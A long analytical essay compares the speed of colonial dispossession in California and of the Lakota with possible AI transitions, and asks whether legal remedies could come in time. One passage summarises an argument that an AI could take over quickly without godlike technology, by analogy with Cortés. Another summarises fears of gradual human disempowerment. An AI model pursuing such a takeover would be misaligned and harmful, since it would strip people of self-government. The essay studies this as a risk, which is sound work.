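# The pace of colonial dispossession and the possible speed of AI transitions

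## The argument from speed and the terms it uses

The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are settler states, meaning that colonists founded them and stayed. In each country the colonists dispossessed the peoples already living there, taking most of their land and, with it, their power to govern themselves there. Much later, some of these peoples regained part of what they had lost through protest movements, court cases and renegotiated treaties. Several writers on artificial intelligence have turned to this history because they think humanity may come to live alongside systems more capable than itself. The history raises the question of whether people who lost standing to AI systems would have time for the remedies that Indigenous peoples used.

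Standing means a group's recognised power to hold property, get a hearing in court, make binding agreements and share in government. A group can lose some of these powers and keep others. An AI transition is the period in which AI systems go from assisting people to doing most economic, scientific and administrative work. People might keep their standing through such a transition. The question is what they could do, and how quickly, if they lost any of it.

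### Who draws the comparison, and what for

Two papers from January 2025 compare humanity's possible future with the Indigenous past. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry that humans could lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, with no sudden seizure of power. They distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people may be materially better off than ever while their share of influence over the economy, culture and the state shrinks.

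Kulveit and colleagues use the Indigenous cultures of present-day North America to illustrate relative disempowerment. Modern tools have let Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work, digital media have carried cultural knowledge further than before, and ties between tribes have grown stronger. Yet these cultures are marginal within the states that surround them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that human culture could end up in a similar position beside a culture produced mostly by AI systems, still lively but with little influence over the future.

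This snapshot describes where these cultures stand now and leaves out how long the losses took and how long anyone spent reversing them. Elsewhere in the paper, Kulveit and colleagues do discuss speed. They argue that AI may develop faster than regulators can adapt, and that faster cultural change would leave societies less time to build up resistance to dangerous ideas, which in the past they did slowly, by experience. They propose faster democratic processes as one countermeasure, and they end by warning that people might lose the usual means of correcting course and be unable to recover. These points contain most of what an argument about speed would need, but Kulveit and colleagues never connect them to the Indigenous example.

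In the other paper, *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) explores a worst case, which he presents as a tail risk, not a forecast. Part of this case is a collapse in human productivity. His example starts with AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind program that wrote code about as well as the median entrant in programming competitions, and its successor, which beat 85 percent of entrants in 2023. A school student who reads about these results has less reason to learn to code. If enough students are discouraged, the same program might beat 95 percent of the next cohort without any improvement. Firms then have more reason to automate, and the cohort after that has even less reason to learn.

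Carvalho thinks earlier waves of automation are not a good precedent for such a decline, because they pushed workers out of manual tasks and into cognitive ones. He briefly considers the fall in literacy after the Western Roman Empire collapsed, but says the closest case is "possibly" the devastation of Indigenous societies under colonialism. Colonial authorities confiscated land and children, and attacked religious rituals, hunting and fishing, and ancestral political institutions. Communities lost the people who would have taught the young, and their members then struggled both to enter the new economy and to keep the old one going. Carvalho takes the comparison to show that a whole society's capabilities can break down, and that the breakdown can reinforce itself once it starts.

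He says little about timing. He thinks the date of any such collapse is unpredictable but that the process could move rapidly, and he expects a point of no return as democratic institutions erode. In his closing pages he writes, "All of this will play out in the next few years." He does not discuss Indigenous land claims, treaty settlements or the length of any recovery. He comes closest in a remark about the industrial revolution, whose benefits reached most people slowly and after great upheaval. He thinks it avoided catastrophe partly because governments introduced universal suffrage and the welfare state.

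So neither paper works out the argument about speed. A likely reason is that both are mainly about preventing losses, and someone trying to prevent a loss has no pressing need to know how long it would take to undo. Carvalho wants a competition policy that limits economic control, legislators chosen partly by lot, and national AI systems outside the United States, all in place before the damage occurs.

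Other writers have used colonial history to argue that power can change hands quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo did so in 2020, in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men. When the final assault on the Aztec capital began in May 1521, he also had at least 80,000 local allies. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with a moderate advantage in technology and cunning can sometimes take a very large territory within a few years, so an AI takeover would not require godlike technology. A reader objected that European diseases were the main cause of the conquests. Kokotajlo first added a caveat about times of chaos, then withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories.

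The Berkman Klein Center's *ai raj* (2025) summarises an essay in which the political scientist Allison Stanger contrasts the East India Company's gradual colonisation of the Indian subcontinent with what she sees as a much faster repetition by technology firms. Her colonisers are companies and their owners, so her essay bears only indirectly on standing lost to AI systems. E-International Relations' *The Silicon Conquistadors* comes closer by comparing people facing AI today to the Aztecs or the Māori on the eve of first contact. These pieces use the comparison to describe the loss of standing, but the argument from speed also needs the history of regaining it.

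### The argument in four premises

Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Colonial losses of land and self-government stretched over long periods.
2. What Indigenous peoples regained, they regained through movements, litigation and renegotiated treaties that took generations.
3. Nobody can make these processes much faster.
4. An AI transition could be over in less time than they need.

Conclusion: if a transition did run that fast, people who lost standing in it could not use these remedies in time.

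The history of North America can make the argument from speed seem persuasive. The University of Groningen's *Resisting the European Onslaught* puts the complete takeover of the continent at nearly 400 years. National Geographic's *Mapping how the U.S. forcibly took Indigenous lands* credits the twentieth-century civil rights push with reviving Indigenous pride, but says it came too late to save ancestral lands. Researchers estimate that Indigenous people have lost nearly 99 percent of that land, though nobody knows the true extent. If remedies came too late even when the loss took centuries, they seem hopeless against a loss that takes a decade.

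A generation is the usual gap between the births of parents and children, about 25 to 30 years, so "generations", in the plural, means at least 50 or 60 years. An AI transition could finish sooner than that without being especially quick by the standards of current forecasts. The premise about AI is only that a transition *could* be that short. The conclusion is therefore about a risk, and someone who thinks a slow transition more likely can still accept every step.

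The conclusion does not strictly need the claim that colonial losses were slow. If the remedies take generations, nobody can hurry them, and the transition is shorter than that, then the transition will end before the remedies are complete, however long colonists took to occupy a continent. The claim adds a contrast between the two cases. A people who lose their land slowly can petition, sue and organise while they still hold some of it, and on this view humanity would have no such interval. If the colonial losses were fast, the contrast would weaken, and the colonial record would then contain quick losses followed by slow and partial recoveries.

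That possibility shows that "in time" is ambiguous. It could mean before the loss is complete. By that standard the remedies mostly failed Indigenous peoples too, since the land had usually gone long before any court or government offered some of it back. It could also mean before the loss becomes permanent, which may be much later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and will have no realistic means of restoring it, now or later. Under that definition, a remedy that takes eighty years is still a remedy if people can start or continue it after the transition.

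The argument from speed therefore depends on an assumption missing from its four premises, that the end of an AI transition would prevent remedies still under way from succeeding. The end of colonial expansion did not have this effect on every Indigenous people, since some have recovered. Whether the end of an AI transition would have it depends as much on power as on speed.

### Three measures of time

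"It took a hundred years" can describe very different histories. Three measures separate them.

Loss time is the number of years from the first serious encroachment on a people's land to the loss of most of it. Waiting time is the number of years in which the people protested but no institution with the power to grant a remedy would hear their claim. Proceeding time is the number of years between the formal start of a claim or negotiation that could succeed and its result.

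An invented example shows how to take the measurements. Suppose a people live in a river valley that settlers want for cattle.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1850 | Settlers fence off the main grazing land |
| 1870 | The people send their first petition, and the governor ignores it |
| 1880 | Settlers now hold more than half of the valley |
| 1960 | Parliament creates a tribunal that can return land, and the people file a claim the same year |
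| 1970 | The tribunal returns part of the valley |

The loss time is 30 years, from 1850 to 1880. The waiting time is 90 years, from the petition of 1870 to the opening of the tribunal in 1960. The proceeding time is ten years. The claim therefore took a century, or three to four generations, but it was being heard for only the last ten years.

The three figures add up to 130 years, but the history from first fence to final ruling lasts 120. The decade from 1870 to 1880 counts twice because the people were already protesting while they were still losing land. In other histories there may be a gap instead, if a people had no safe way to protest for some years after the loss.

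A lawsuit counts toward proceeding time only if the court has the power to grant a remedy. Suppose the valley people had sued in 1900 and the judges had dismissed the case because the law allowed no Indigenous group to sue over land. The claim could not have succeeded, so the years spent on it would count as waiting time. So would years spent petitioning an official with no authority over land. In some real cases, it is arguable whether a court lacked the power to grant a remedy or had it and declined to use it.

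Loss time is also difficult to measure, partly because it depends on whose loss is counted. The University of Groningen page that gives nearly 400 years for the continent also describes the tribes quickly losing control of their territories, one by one. Both can be true, since a frontier that takes centuries to cross a continent may cross any one valley in a few years. This report defines loss time for a single people, because each people had to respond in the time it had.

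The other difficulty is that the measure ends once most of the land is gone, though the taking often went on well after that. A short loss time can therefore be part of a much longer history of dispossession. Indigenous people in the United States lost another two-thirds of their land between 1895 and 1988, according to National Geographic. A major cause was the Dawes Act, a federal law that divided commonly held land into individual plots, which many of the new owners later had to sell. Congress ended that policy in 1934.

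The choice of measure matters most for the premise that nobody can make the remedies much faster. If an AI transition lasted 15 years, a remedy that took a full century, as the valley people's claim did, would come too late. A remedy that took only the ten years of proceedings would arrive with five years to spare, as long as a tribunal with real power was open on the first day and someone filed at once. The other 90 years in the example were spent waiting because a government refused to listen, and a parliament ended the wait with a single statute that it could have passed in 1871.

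If the figures were reversed, so that the people waited ten years and the tribunal then sat for 90, hearing witnesses, surveying boundaries and negotiating, the total would still be a century. But a willing government could do much less to shorten it, unless it cut steps that the parties may need for a fair result. Whether remedies could run faster therefore depends on which of these two histories the real cases resemble.

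Waiting time also has no natural upper limit. A proceeding tends to reach some result, even a bad one, but those in power can refuse to hear a claim for as long as they choose. In the example, the refusal lasted 90 years and ended because parliament changed its mind. If it had not, the valley people would still be waiting, and faster tribunals would not have helped them.

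## California, 1846 to 1873: dispossession within one generation

The figures that make dispossession look slow are mostly national. The United States took more than 1.5 billion acres from Indigenous peoples between 1776 and 1887, an average of about 13.5 million acres a year, according to a map by the historian Claudio Saunt in Slate's *Interactive Time-Lapse Map* (2014).

An average like this is a poor guide to what happened to any one people. If a hundred peoples each had 15 million acres, and a government took all the land of one people every year, it would need a century to take all 1.5 billion acres. Yet each people would have at most a year to respond once the government began taking their land. The real losses overlapped and varied in length, but many peoples can still lose their land quickly even when the national process is long.

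Saunt worked from maps that the Bureau of American Ethnology, a research unit of the Smithsonian, produced in 1899. A reader can look up the date of each transfer and the treaty or executive order behind it. Treaties often described boundaries loosely, and Saunt argues that the government could not have taken this much land so quickly if it had followed the law more closely and drawn the boundaries exactly.

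The other well-known national figure, a loss of 98.9 percent, comes from *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow et al., 2021). The paper uses treaties, court records, government reports and Indigenous nations' own publications to compare each tribe's earliest documented lands in the contiguous United States with the land it holds today. The 98.9 percent figure counts a place once for every tribe with a documented presence there, so the starting total is 54.9 million square kilometres, about seven times the area of the contiguous United States. When each place is counted only once, the loss is 93.9 percent, from about 7 million square kilometres to 427,000.

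Neither percentage is exact. For the historical period, Farrell and colleagues counted a whole county as a tribe's land if the tribe had any territory in it, which raises the estimated loss, while gaps in the records lower it. The broad result is still hard to dispute, since 42 percent of the tribes in the data have no recognised land today. But the comparison has only two points in time, "historical" and "present day", so a people who lost everything in five years would look the same as one who lost everything over two centuries.

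### From 150,000 people to 30,000

California is a good test of the premise because so many outsiders arrived there at once. The United States took it from Mexico in January 1847, and James Marshall found gold a year later. According to Madley's *California's Yuki Indians* (2008), perhaps 150,000 Indigenous people and only 13,000 others lived there before the gold rush. More than 250,000 gold seekers came between 1849 and 1852, according to Macmillan's history textbook *The American Promise*. By 1860, census-takers had counted more than 360,000 newcomers.

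The Indigenous population had meanwhile collapsed. Madley cites an estimate of 25,000 to 30,000 for 1865, and he gives 30,000 for 1873 in a later lecture, summarised in USC Shoah Foundation's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians*. Indigenous people outnumbered outsiders by about eleven to one in 1847 and were outnumbered by at least twelve to one less than twenty years later.

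The decline had begun well before the Americans came. During the 77 years in which Spaniards, Russians and Mexicans colonised the coast, the Indigenous population fell from perhaps 310,000 to 150,000, according to Truthout's *Does the Mass Murder of Indigenous Americans in California Qualify as Genocide*. It then fell by another four-fifths in the next 27 years. For peoples near the coastal missions, serious encroachment began as early as 1769, and dispossession may have taken close to a century. Spain and Mexico left most of the interior alone, so serious encroachment there began in 1848 or later.

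The Yuki lived in and around Round Valley, about 150 miles north of San Francisco. Their dispossession began on 15 May 1854, when six men from Missouri rode into the valley and killed perhaps 40 people. Settlers followed in 1856 with cattle, which ate the plants that the Yuki gathered. Hungry Yuki killed some of the cattle, and the settlers formed parties to kill Yuki in return. One settler testified that a party killed 50 or 60 people on an average trip and sometimes went out two or three times a week. In another record of his testimony, the figure is 15 or 20 a trip, which would still have emptied the valley quickly. In 1864 a federal official counted 85 Yuki men and 215 women on the reservation there.

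Historians disagree about how many Yuki there had been. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber thought 2,000 the most conservative estimate, the demographer Sherburne Cook calculated 6,880, and Madley gives a range of 6,000 to 20,000. Even if Kroeber's figure is right, 85 percent of the Yuki were gone within ten years, and if Madley's range is right, at least 95 percent were.

Disease could explain a decline this steep, and critics also raised it as the objection to Kokotajlo's use of the Spanish conquests. Cook attributed about 60 percent of the statewide decline to disease. Among the Yuki, though, Madley finds no evidence of a lethal epidemic between 1854 and 1864, apart from venereal disease, which would have reduced births. The government agent who visited Round Valley in June 1856 did not see one sick person.

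Madley concludes that the Yuki suffered genocide as the United Nations defined it in 1948. The definition requires intent to destroy a group in whole or in part, but no particular motive, so it can cover settlers who killed to get pasture. Others who have studied Round Valley prefer to call most of the killing a conflict. At least in this valley, people set the pace of the loss and other people could have slowed it, which is what matters for the argument from speed.

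### Forced labour and the militia

California's first legislature passed an Act for the Government and Protection of Indians in April 1850, before California became a state. *Early California Laws and Policies Related to California Indians* (Johnston-Dodds, 2002) explains that the act let settlers obtain Indian children from a local justice of the peace and keep their earnings until boys turned 18 and girls turned 15. Officials could arrest an Indian adult for loitering and hire him out to the highest bidder for up to four months. In 1860 legislators extended the system to adults and prisoners of war, and a settler who indentured a boy at 15 could now keep him until he was 30. Madley estimates that whites kidnapped and enslaved about 10,000 Indigenous Californians between 1850 and 1863, including at least 3,000 children.

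The act did forbid landowners to force Indians out of villages where they had lived for years, and it set a fine for anyone who forcibly moved Indians or compelled them to work. But it also barred courts from convicting a white man on Indian testimony, so in most cases the victims could not prove the offence. An 1855 amendment allowed Indians to testify in cases under the act, though legal handbooks of the 1860s still listed the general ban as in force. The legislature repealed the indenture provisions in 1863 and the last of the act in 1937.

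The state also paid for killing. In January 1851 Governor Peter Burnett told legislators to expect that "a war of extermination will continue to be waged" until the Indians were extinct. Johnston-Dodds found claims of $1,293,179 for militia campaigns between 1850 and 1859. Madley's figure is higher, about $1.7 million, according to journalist Erin Blakemore. In 1861 Congress agreed to repay the state about half of what it had spent on the later campaigns. On the last day of 1854, 116 militia volunteers attacked the Tolowa and killed hundreds, with one casualty of their own.

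Legislators knew about the violence against Native people. In 1860, a legislative committee toured Mendocino County, which includes Round Valley, and took testimony from settlers. The committee's majority refused to call the violence there a war, because the victims were not fighting back, and recommended a law to protect them. That same year, the legislature extended forced indenture to Native adults.

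### The eighteen treaties

The federal government tried to negotiate with California tribes, and its three commissioners signed eighteen treaties between March 1851 and January 1852. The commissioners reached only some of the peoples in the state, and counts of the tribes that signed range from 67 to 119. Those tribes were to keep about 7.5 million acres, or 7.5 percent of California, and receive livestock, tools, schools and teachers. In return, they gave up their claims to all other land.

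Many settlers had already staked claims inside the proposed reservations. A committee of the state legislature objected that the treaties would give Indians exclusive rights to mines that white miners had been free to work, and both houses voted heavily against ratification. President Millard Fillmore submitted the treaties to the United States Senate in June 1852, and the Senate rejected them in secret session that summer. The vote was 37 to none, according to *32nd Congress > Senate > Vote 128* in Voteview's database of congressional votes.

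In March 1853 Congress authorised five military reservations of at most 25,000 acres each, in total a sixtieth of the land the commissioners had promised. It gave the tribes no title to them. Five years after the discovery of gold, peoples who had used more than 75 million acres held almost no land that federal law would protect. Many still lived on their land, and settlers took years more to occupy it.

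The Senate kept the treaties secret for over half a century. It lifted the secrecy order on 18 January 1905, and the text was ordered reprinted the next day. It is now catalogued as the Office of Indian Affairs' *18 treaties made with Indians in California, 1851, 1852* (1905). Until 1905, anyone who wanted to press the government to keep its promises had no public text to cite.

### The claims of the twentieth century

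Even after the treaties were published, the tribes could not sue over them without a special act of Congress. The Court of Claims heard suits for money against the federal government, but it had no general power to rule on moral claims, and an unratified treaty created only a moral claim. Congress passed the necessary law in May 1928, allowing California's attorney general to sue on the Indians' behalf, and he filed in August 1929. The court ruled for the Indians in *The Indians of California* in October 1942, remarking that the matter had lain dormant for almost eighty years. It entered judgment in December 1944.

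The sum was small because Congress had written the law to price the promised land at $1.25 an acre and let the government deduct what it had spent over the years on the Indians' support, education and health. The land and the promised goods and services, minus the value of existing reservations, came to about $17.05 million. The government deducted about $12.03 million, which left $5.02 million, or roughly $212 for each of the 23,671 people on the official roll. The court found no taking for which the Constitution required compensation, so the government owed no interest for the 92 years since 1852. The deductions included 66,620 acres by mistake, and Congress later ordered the Treasury to credit the $83,275 they were worth, with interest, according to OpenJurist's *25 USC 661*.

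The Indian Claims Commission, a tribunal that Congress created in 1946, made a second award in July 1964, granting the Indians of California $29.1 million (Bureau of Indian Affairs, *Indian Claims Commission Awards Over $38.5 M to Indian Tribes in 1964*, 1965). Both awards were in money and returned no land.

| Measure | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Loss time, the Yuki | 1854 to 1864 | About 10 years |
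| Loss time, other inland peoples | 1848 to between 1865 and 1873 | About 17 to 25 years |
| Waiting time | 1852 or 1905 to 1928 | 76 years, or 23 |
| Proceeding time, first claim | 1929 to 1944 | 15 years |
| Proceeding time, second claim | 1946 to 1964 | At most 18 years |

The loss times are approximate because the loss of land is dated partly by the fall in population. If a people lost most of its land some years before its population reached its lowest point, the true loss time is shorter. The waiting time depends on when protest began. Yuki men were already asking a government agent to protect their families in 1856, which supports the longer figure. But many survivors had no safe way to protest for years afterwards, and counting only the period when the treaties were public gives 23 years.

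### What set the speed

The legal historian Stuart Banner has compared how colonists took land around the Pacific. According to the Publishers Weekly review of his book *Possessing the Pacific*, his explanation rests on three factors: the speed of white settlement, the extent of Indigenous political organisation, and whether Indigenous people farmed, which colonists equated with ownership. All three counted against Indigenous Californians. Most of them did not farm and lived in small groups with few ties between them, and the settlers came in enormous numbers.

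Settlers in Oregon, as in California, claimed land before any treaty, and the Senate rejected the first treaties in both places in 1852. But Lorincz, in a review of Banner's *Possessing the Pacific*, points out two differences. Oregon's settlers were few enough to struggle against Indigenous resistance, and their territorial government could not grant title to land, so they needed Washington to make a deal. Congress paid for new negotiations in 1854. California's settlers were strong enough to take land without a treaty, and the Senate never returned to the question there. Oregon's weaker settlers had to go through a legal process, but the resulting treaties were hardly free bargains, since one official threatened that those who refused to sign would "walk in blood knee deep."

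Gold made the land valuable at once, which brought settlers and gave them a reason not to wait. Law could have slowed them, and California had a fair amount of it on paper. The federal government had treated tribes as its wards since a Supreme Court ruling of 1831, but it repeatedly declined to act on that responsibility. In 1855 the secretary of war, Jefferson Davis, refused to send troops against slave raiders, saying that was a job for civil officers. The army did station 17 dragoons in Round Valley in January 1859. When their lieutenant arrested a settler for beating an Indian with a club, 25 armed men surrounded his house, the prisoner escaped, and the army told the lieutenant to avoid arresting whites.

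The Mapuche of southern Chile held out for far longer. Spain invaded in the mid-sixteenth century, but an uprising that began in 1598 destroyed most of the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River, and in 1641 Spain accepted a frontier there. The Mapuche remained independent until the Chilean army occupied their territory between 1861 and 1883. Measured from the first invasion, their loss time was more than three hundred years. Yet most of the loss came in the last 22 years, about as quickly as in inland California, once a neighbouring state had both a reason to want the land and the strength to take it. Tonga avoided this stage. Few settlers went there, and its king added a ban on selling land to foreigners to the constitution. *Possessing the Pacific* (Moreton-Robinson, 2008) notes that the ban is still in force.

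Premise 1 holds for continents but not for many of the peoples who lived on them. California was an extreme case and does not show how common such speed was, but it was not unique. The United States took the Black Hills from the Lakota nine years after promising by treaty to let them keep the land. An AI transition that lasted ten or twenty years would therefore be about as fast as the dispossession of the Yuki or their neighbours.

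The contrast with a slow colonial past doesn't hold for peoples like these, but the argument's conclusion can stand without it. If anything, California makes the worry more concrete. The first claim's 15 years in court might fit inside a slow AI transition, but the claim could not begin until 1929, more than half a century after the loss was over.

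## The Lakota: the bison slaughter and the Black Hills claim

The Lakota, the western branch of the Sioux, controlled the northern Plains for most of the nineteenth century, according to Encyclopedia.com's *United States v. Sioux Nation*. The United States promised them the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, in a ratified treaty, whereas Indigenous Californians had to base their first claim on treaties that the Senate had rejected. Between 1874 and 1883, the Lakota lost both the Black Hills and the bison herds that had fed, clothed and housed them.

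The bison disappeared slowly in some regions and within about a decade in others, so economists have been able to compare the harm done by sudden and slow losses. The Black Hills claim shows how slow remedies for dispossession can be. It took 103 years, even though it should have moved at least as quickly as any other Indigenous claim.

### The end of the herds

Between ten and thirty million bison lived in North America before Europeans settled there. Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2023) recount in *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* that the bison east of the Mississippi dwindled over several generations. Settlers hunted them, cattle competed with them for food, and years of drought worsened the decline.

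On the Great Plains, the bison disappeared much faster. The Union Pacific Railroad, finished in 1869, opened the interior to hunters, and in 1871 tanners in England and Germany found a way to make saleable leather from bison hides. In 1875 alone, traders shipped about a million hides from the United States to England and France. The southern herd was gone by 1879. The Lakota held their last bison hunt in 1882, and by 1883 the northern herd was gone too. The bison population had fallen from about 8 million to fewer than 500.

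Many army commanders believed Native people would never settle on reservations while there were bison to hunt, and generals encouraged their troops to shoot the animals for food, sport or practice.

Hardly anyone expected the herds to vanish so soon. In the late 1860s several Plains nations gave up large territories for public goods, yearly payments and an exclusive right to hunt bison. That right gave them about fifteen years of hunting. *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones 2019), an earlier version of the study, includes a historian's account of Comanche men who left their reservation for a traditional hunt in the spring of 1878. They knew that hide hunters had killed a great many animals but had never doubted that some herds were left, and they found only carcasses and bones.

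### Height, child deaths and income

To measure the damage, Feir and colleagues first identified the nations that had relied on bison. They laid a map of the herds' range in 1870, which William Hornaday had drawn for the Smithsonian, over maps of ancestral territories. Some nations, such as the Mandan, lived among the bison but were mainly farmers, so the researchers also required that anthropologists had recorded bison as one of a nation's main foods. They then compared the 23 nations exposed to the slaughter with 106 that had never relied on bison.

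No one collected comprehensive figures on Native incomes before 1900, so Feir and colleagues used height for that period, because it reflects how well people ate as children. The anthropologist Franz Boas and his team measured thousands of Native people between 1889 and 1903. Among men born before the slaughter, those from the bison nations averaged 171 centimetres and those from other nations 169.

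Feir and colleagues compared the heights of people born before and after the herds disappeared, then compared the change in the bison nations with the change in other nations. This method removes the effect of any fixed difference between the two groups of nations. Heights in the bison nations fell by 1.8 to 2.9 centimetres more than in the other nations, depending on the sample and the controls. At the upper end of that range, the bison nations lost their entire height advantage.

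Boas could measure only survivors, so if the shortest and weakest children had died, the true effect was larger. Many children did die, according to the 1900 census, which asked mothers how many children they had borne and how many were still alive. Among mothers born after the slaughter began, the share of children surviving was about 16 percentage points lower in the bison nations. Men of working age in those nations were also 19 points less likely to report an occupation.

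From 1945 to 2019, income per person on the bison nations' reservations was about 25 percent lower than on the other reservations, or roughly $3,100 a year in 2010 dollars, and the gap did not narrow. Differences in farmland, self-government and the Dawes Act do not explain it. Controlling for colonial history, such as when settlers and railways arrived, shrinks the gap by about a third and makes the estimate less certain.

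The census and income results are weaker evidence than the heights because they compare nations only after the slaughter, so some other difference between the groups could account for part of the gap. The estimates have also changed between drafts. In a previous version of the paper, the occupation gap was 29.7 points and the income gap was 28 percent (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones 2022). The direction of both gaps was the same in every draft, so it is more reliable than their exact size.

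### Sudden loss against gradual loss

These comparisons cannot settle whether speed mattered, because the comparison nations had never relied on bison. Feir and colleagues tested speed separately in the 2019 version of their paper, but not in the 2023 version, which the *Review of Economic Studies* later published. For the 2019 test, they used Hornaday's outlines of the bison's range in 1730, 1870 and 1889. They counted the loss as gradual where bison disappeared from a nation's territory between 1730 and 1870, and as rapid where bison disappeared between 1870 and 1889.

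Among men from bison-reliant nations, heights fell by about 5 to 9 centimetres more after a rapid loss of the bison than after a gradual one. With controls for railways and wars, the estimate is about 4.5 centimetres. When Feir and colleagues also limit the sample to people aged 5 to 35, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of zero.

The larger figures are hard to reconcile with the 2023 version, in which people in the nations exposed to the slaughter lost less than 3 centimetres of height relative to people in nations that never hunted bison for a living. For both results to hold, people in the gradual-loss nations would have had to grow taller relative to those other nations, but in the 2019 version they grew shorter. The two versions use different samples and definitions, which may explain some of the conflict, but a difference of 9 centimetres is probably an overestimate.

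The 2019 version uses income figures from 2000. Compared with reservations whose peoples had not relied on bison, average income was about 20 percent lower where the bison had disappeared gradually and about 40 percent lower where they had disappeared rapidly. A gradual loss therefore did not guarantee recovery, even with more than a century to adjust.

The difference between 20 and 40 percent is less certain than it looks. The most direct test compares only the bison-reliant nations with each other. With the full set of controls, those that lost the herds rapidly had incomes about $1,550 lower than those that lost them gradually, on reservations where the average was around $8,600. But this test has only 72 observations, and the result is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In Canada, Feir and colleagues found no large difference between gradual and rapid loss, perhaps because the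 Canadian nations differed too little in how fast they lost the herds.

Another possible explanation is that the nations that lost their bison slowly had depended on them less, and so would have suffered less however fast the herds disappeared. Woodland herds were thinner than those on the open Plains, so people in the woodlands often hunted deer and hare as well. Feir and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report similar results with other measures of reliance, including one based on anthropologists' accounts. Those results make this explanation less likely but do not rule it out.

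Sudden loss of the bison probably did more harm than gradual loss. The evidence for this is stronger in the case of the children who grew up without bison than in the case of their descendants' incomes a century later.

### Why the bison nations did not recover

When an industry collapses, people usually move away or take up other work, but the bison nations had trouble doing either. Well into the twentieth century, people on reservations generally needed permission from an Indian agent, the federal official in charge, to leave. Cattle ranching would have suited many of them, since they had grassland and knew how to manage herds. But agents often resisted it, and few people could borrow enough to start. The government mostly paid for crop farming, which many of the bison nations had little experience with.

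Nations that had farmed before the slaughter did much better in the long run. In the 2019 version, Feir and colleagues estimate that a strong farming tradition offset up to 90 percent of the lasting income loss among nations that lost the bison rapidly. The health of these farming nations had initially suffered about as much as that of the others. They recovered because they already knew how to farm, the one kind of work the government supported.

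The 2023 version puts more weight on access to credit. By 1930, men from the bison nations were about as likely as other Native men to work in agriculture, but 11 percentage points less likely to work in manufacturing, mining or construction, which required more capital. Nations farther from a bank in 1870 also had larger income gaps more than a century later. This last result is fairly weak, because it shrinks by about a third and loses statistical significance when Feir and colleagues control for how densely settled each area was.

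In both explanations, the speed of the loss is only part of the problem. The rapid loss left people no time to build another livelihood before they needed one. Federal rules and a shortage of credit then made it hard to build one, and the government could have changed its rules at any point.

### The treaty of 1868 and the taking of the Black Hills

The Lakota's loss of the Black Hills is much better documented than the bison slaughter. Justice Harry Blackmun recounted it at length in the Supreme Court's 1980 opinion in *United States v. Sioux Nation*, which FindLaw reproduces.

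In 1866 and 1867 the Sioux, led by Red Cloud, fought to keep settlers off land that earlier treaties had recognised as theirs. In the Fort Laramie Treaty of April 1868, the United States set aside the Great Sioux Reservation, about half of present-day South Dakota, for the "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of the Sioux. The treaty barred unauthorised outsiders from settling there or passing through. Any later sale of reservation land would be invalid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed.

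The Sioux also kept the right to hunt on certain lands outside the reservation, as long as bison ranged there "in such numbers as to justify the chase". Hide hunters could therefore end this right by killing enough bison, without anyone formally breaking the treaty.

An army expedition reported gold in the Black Hills in 1874, according to PastPaperHero's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians, 448 U.S. 371 (1980)*. That September General Philip Sheridan ordered troops to keep prospectors out by force. He added that he would gladly support settlement if Congress ended the Sioux's treaty rights, and local newspapers printed his instructions.

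The government tried to buy the Black Hills in 1875. Sioux leaders knew about the gold and would not sell for less than $70 million. Government commissioners offered $6 million, or $400,000 a year in rent, and the talks broke down. By early November President Ulysses Grant had decided that the army should stop resisting the miners, and he wanted the decision kept confidential.

In December 1875 federal officials ordered Sioux hunters who were off the reservation to return by 31 January. Many were hunting where the treaty allowed it, and the winter was too severe for them to get back in time. The army then treated them as hostile. The Sioux defeated George Custer's troops at the Little Bighorn in June, but the army took the weapons and horses of those who later surrendered, who could then survive only on government rations.

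In August 1876 Congress stopped paying for those rations until the Sioux gave up the Black Hills and their hunting grounds outside the reservation. A new commission arrived in September with an agreement already written. Only about 10 percent of the adult men signed it. Congress enacted it anyway on 28 February 1877, less than nine years after the treaty and about three years after the report of gold.

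### A strong claim, 1877 to 1980

The Sioux regarded the 1877 act as a breach of the treaty, but, like the California tribes, they could not sue without a special act of Congress. They lobbied for years and got one in June 1920. In 1923 they filed a petition in the Court of Claims, arguing that the government had taken the Black Hills without the just compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires.

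The case lasted 19 years. In 1942 the judges dismissed it, ruling that the 1920 act did not authorise them to ask whether Congress had paid enough for the Hills. They called the claim a moral one that the Fifth Amendment did not protect.

The Lakota had another chance in 1946, when Congress created the Indian Claims Commission to hear all of the tribes' existing grievances against the United States. The law also let tribes win damages if the government had failed to deal with them fairly and honourably, even if it had not violated the Constitution. Damages on this ground carried no interest, however, and after seventy years the interest was worth far more than the land's original price.

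The Sioux brought the Black Hills claim to the Commission in 1950. It ruled in 1954 that they had failed to prove their case, and they lost an appeal in 1956. They then persuaded the Court of Claims that their former lawyer had left the record inadequate, and the Commission reopened the case in November 1958. What Blackmun called "procedural sparring" took up most of the next ten years. The Commission did not settle on the three questions it needed to answer until October 1968: what the United States had acquired in 1877, what it had given in exchange, and, if it had given nothing in exchange, whether it had paid anything at all. The Commission took another six years to answer them.

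In 1974 the Commission decided by four votes to one that Congress had taken the Hills and owed just compensation. The government appealed to avoid paying interest. It did not dispute that it had dealt dishonourably, which already entitled the Sioux to about $17.5 million.

The Court of Claims ruled for the government in 1975. Its judges wrote that "a more ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings" would probably never be found in American history. But they held that they could not reopen the constitutional claim because the court had already decided it, "rightly or wrongly", in 1942. They noted that Congress could still fix the problem.

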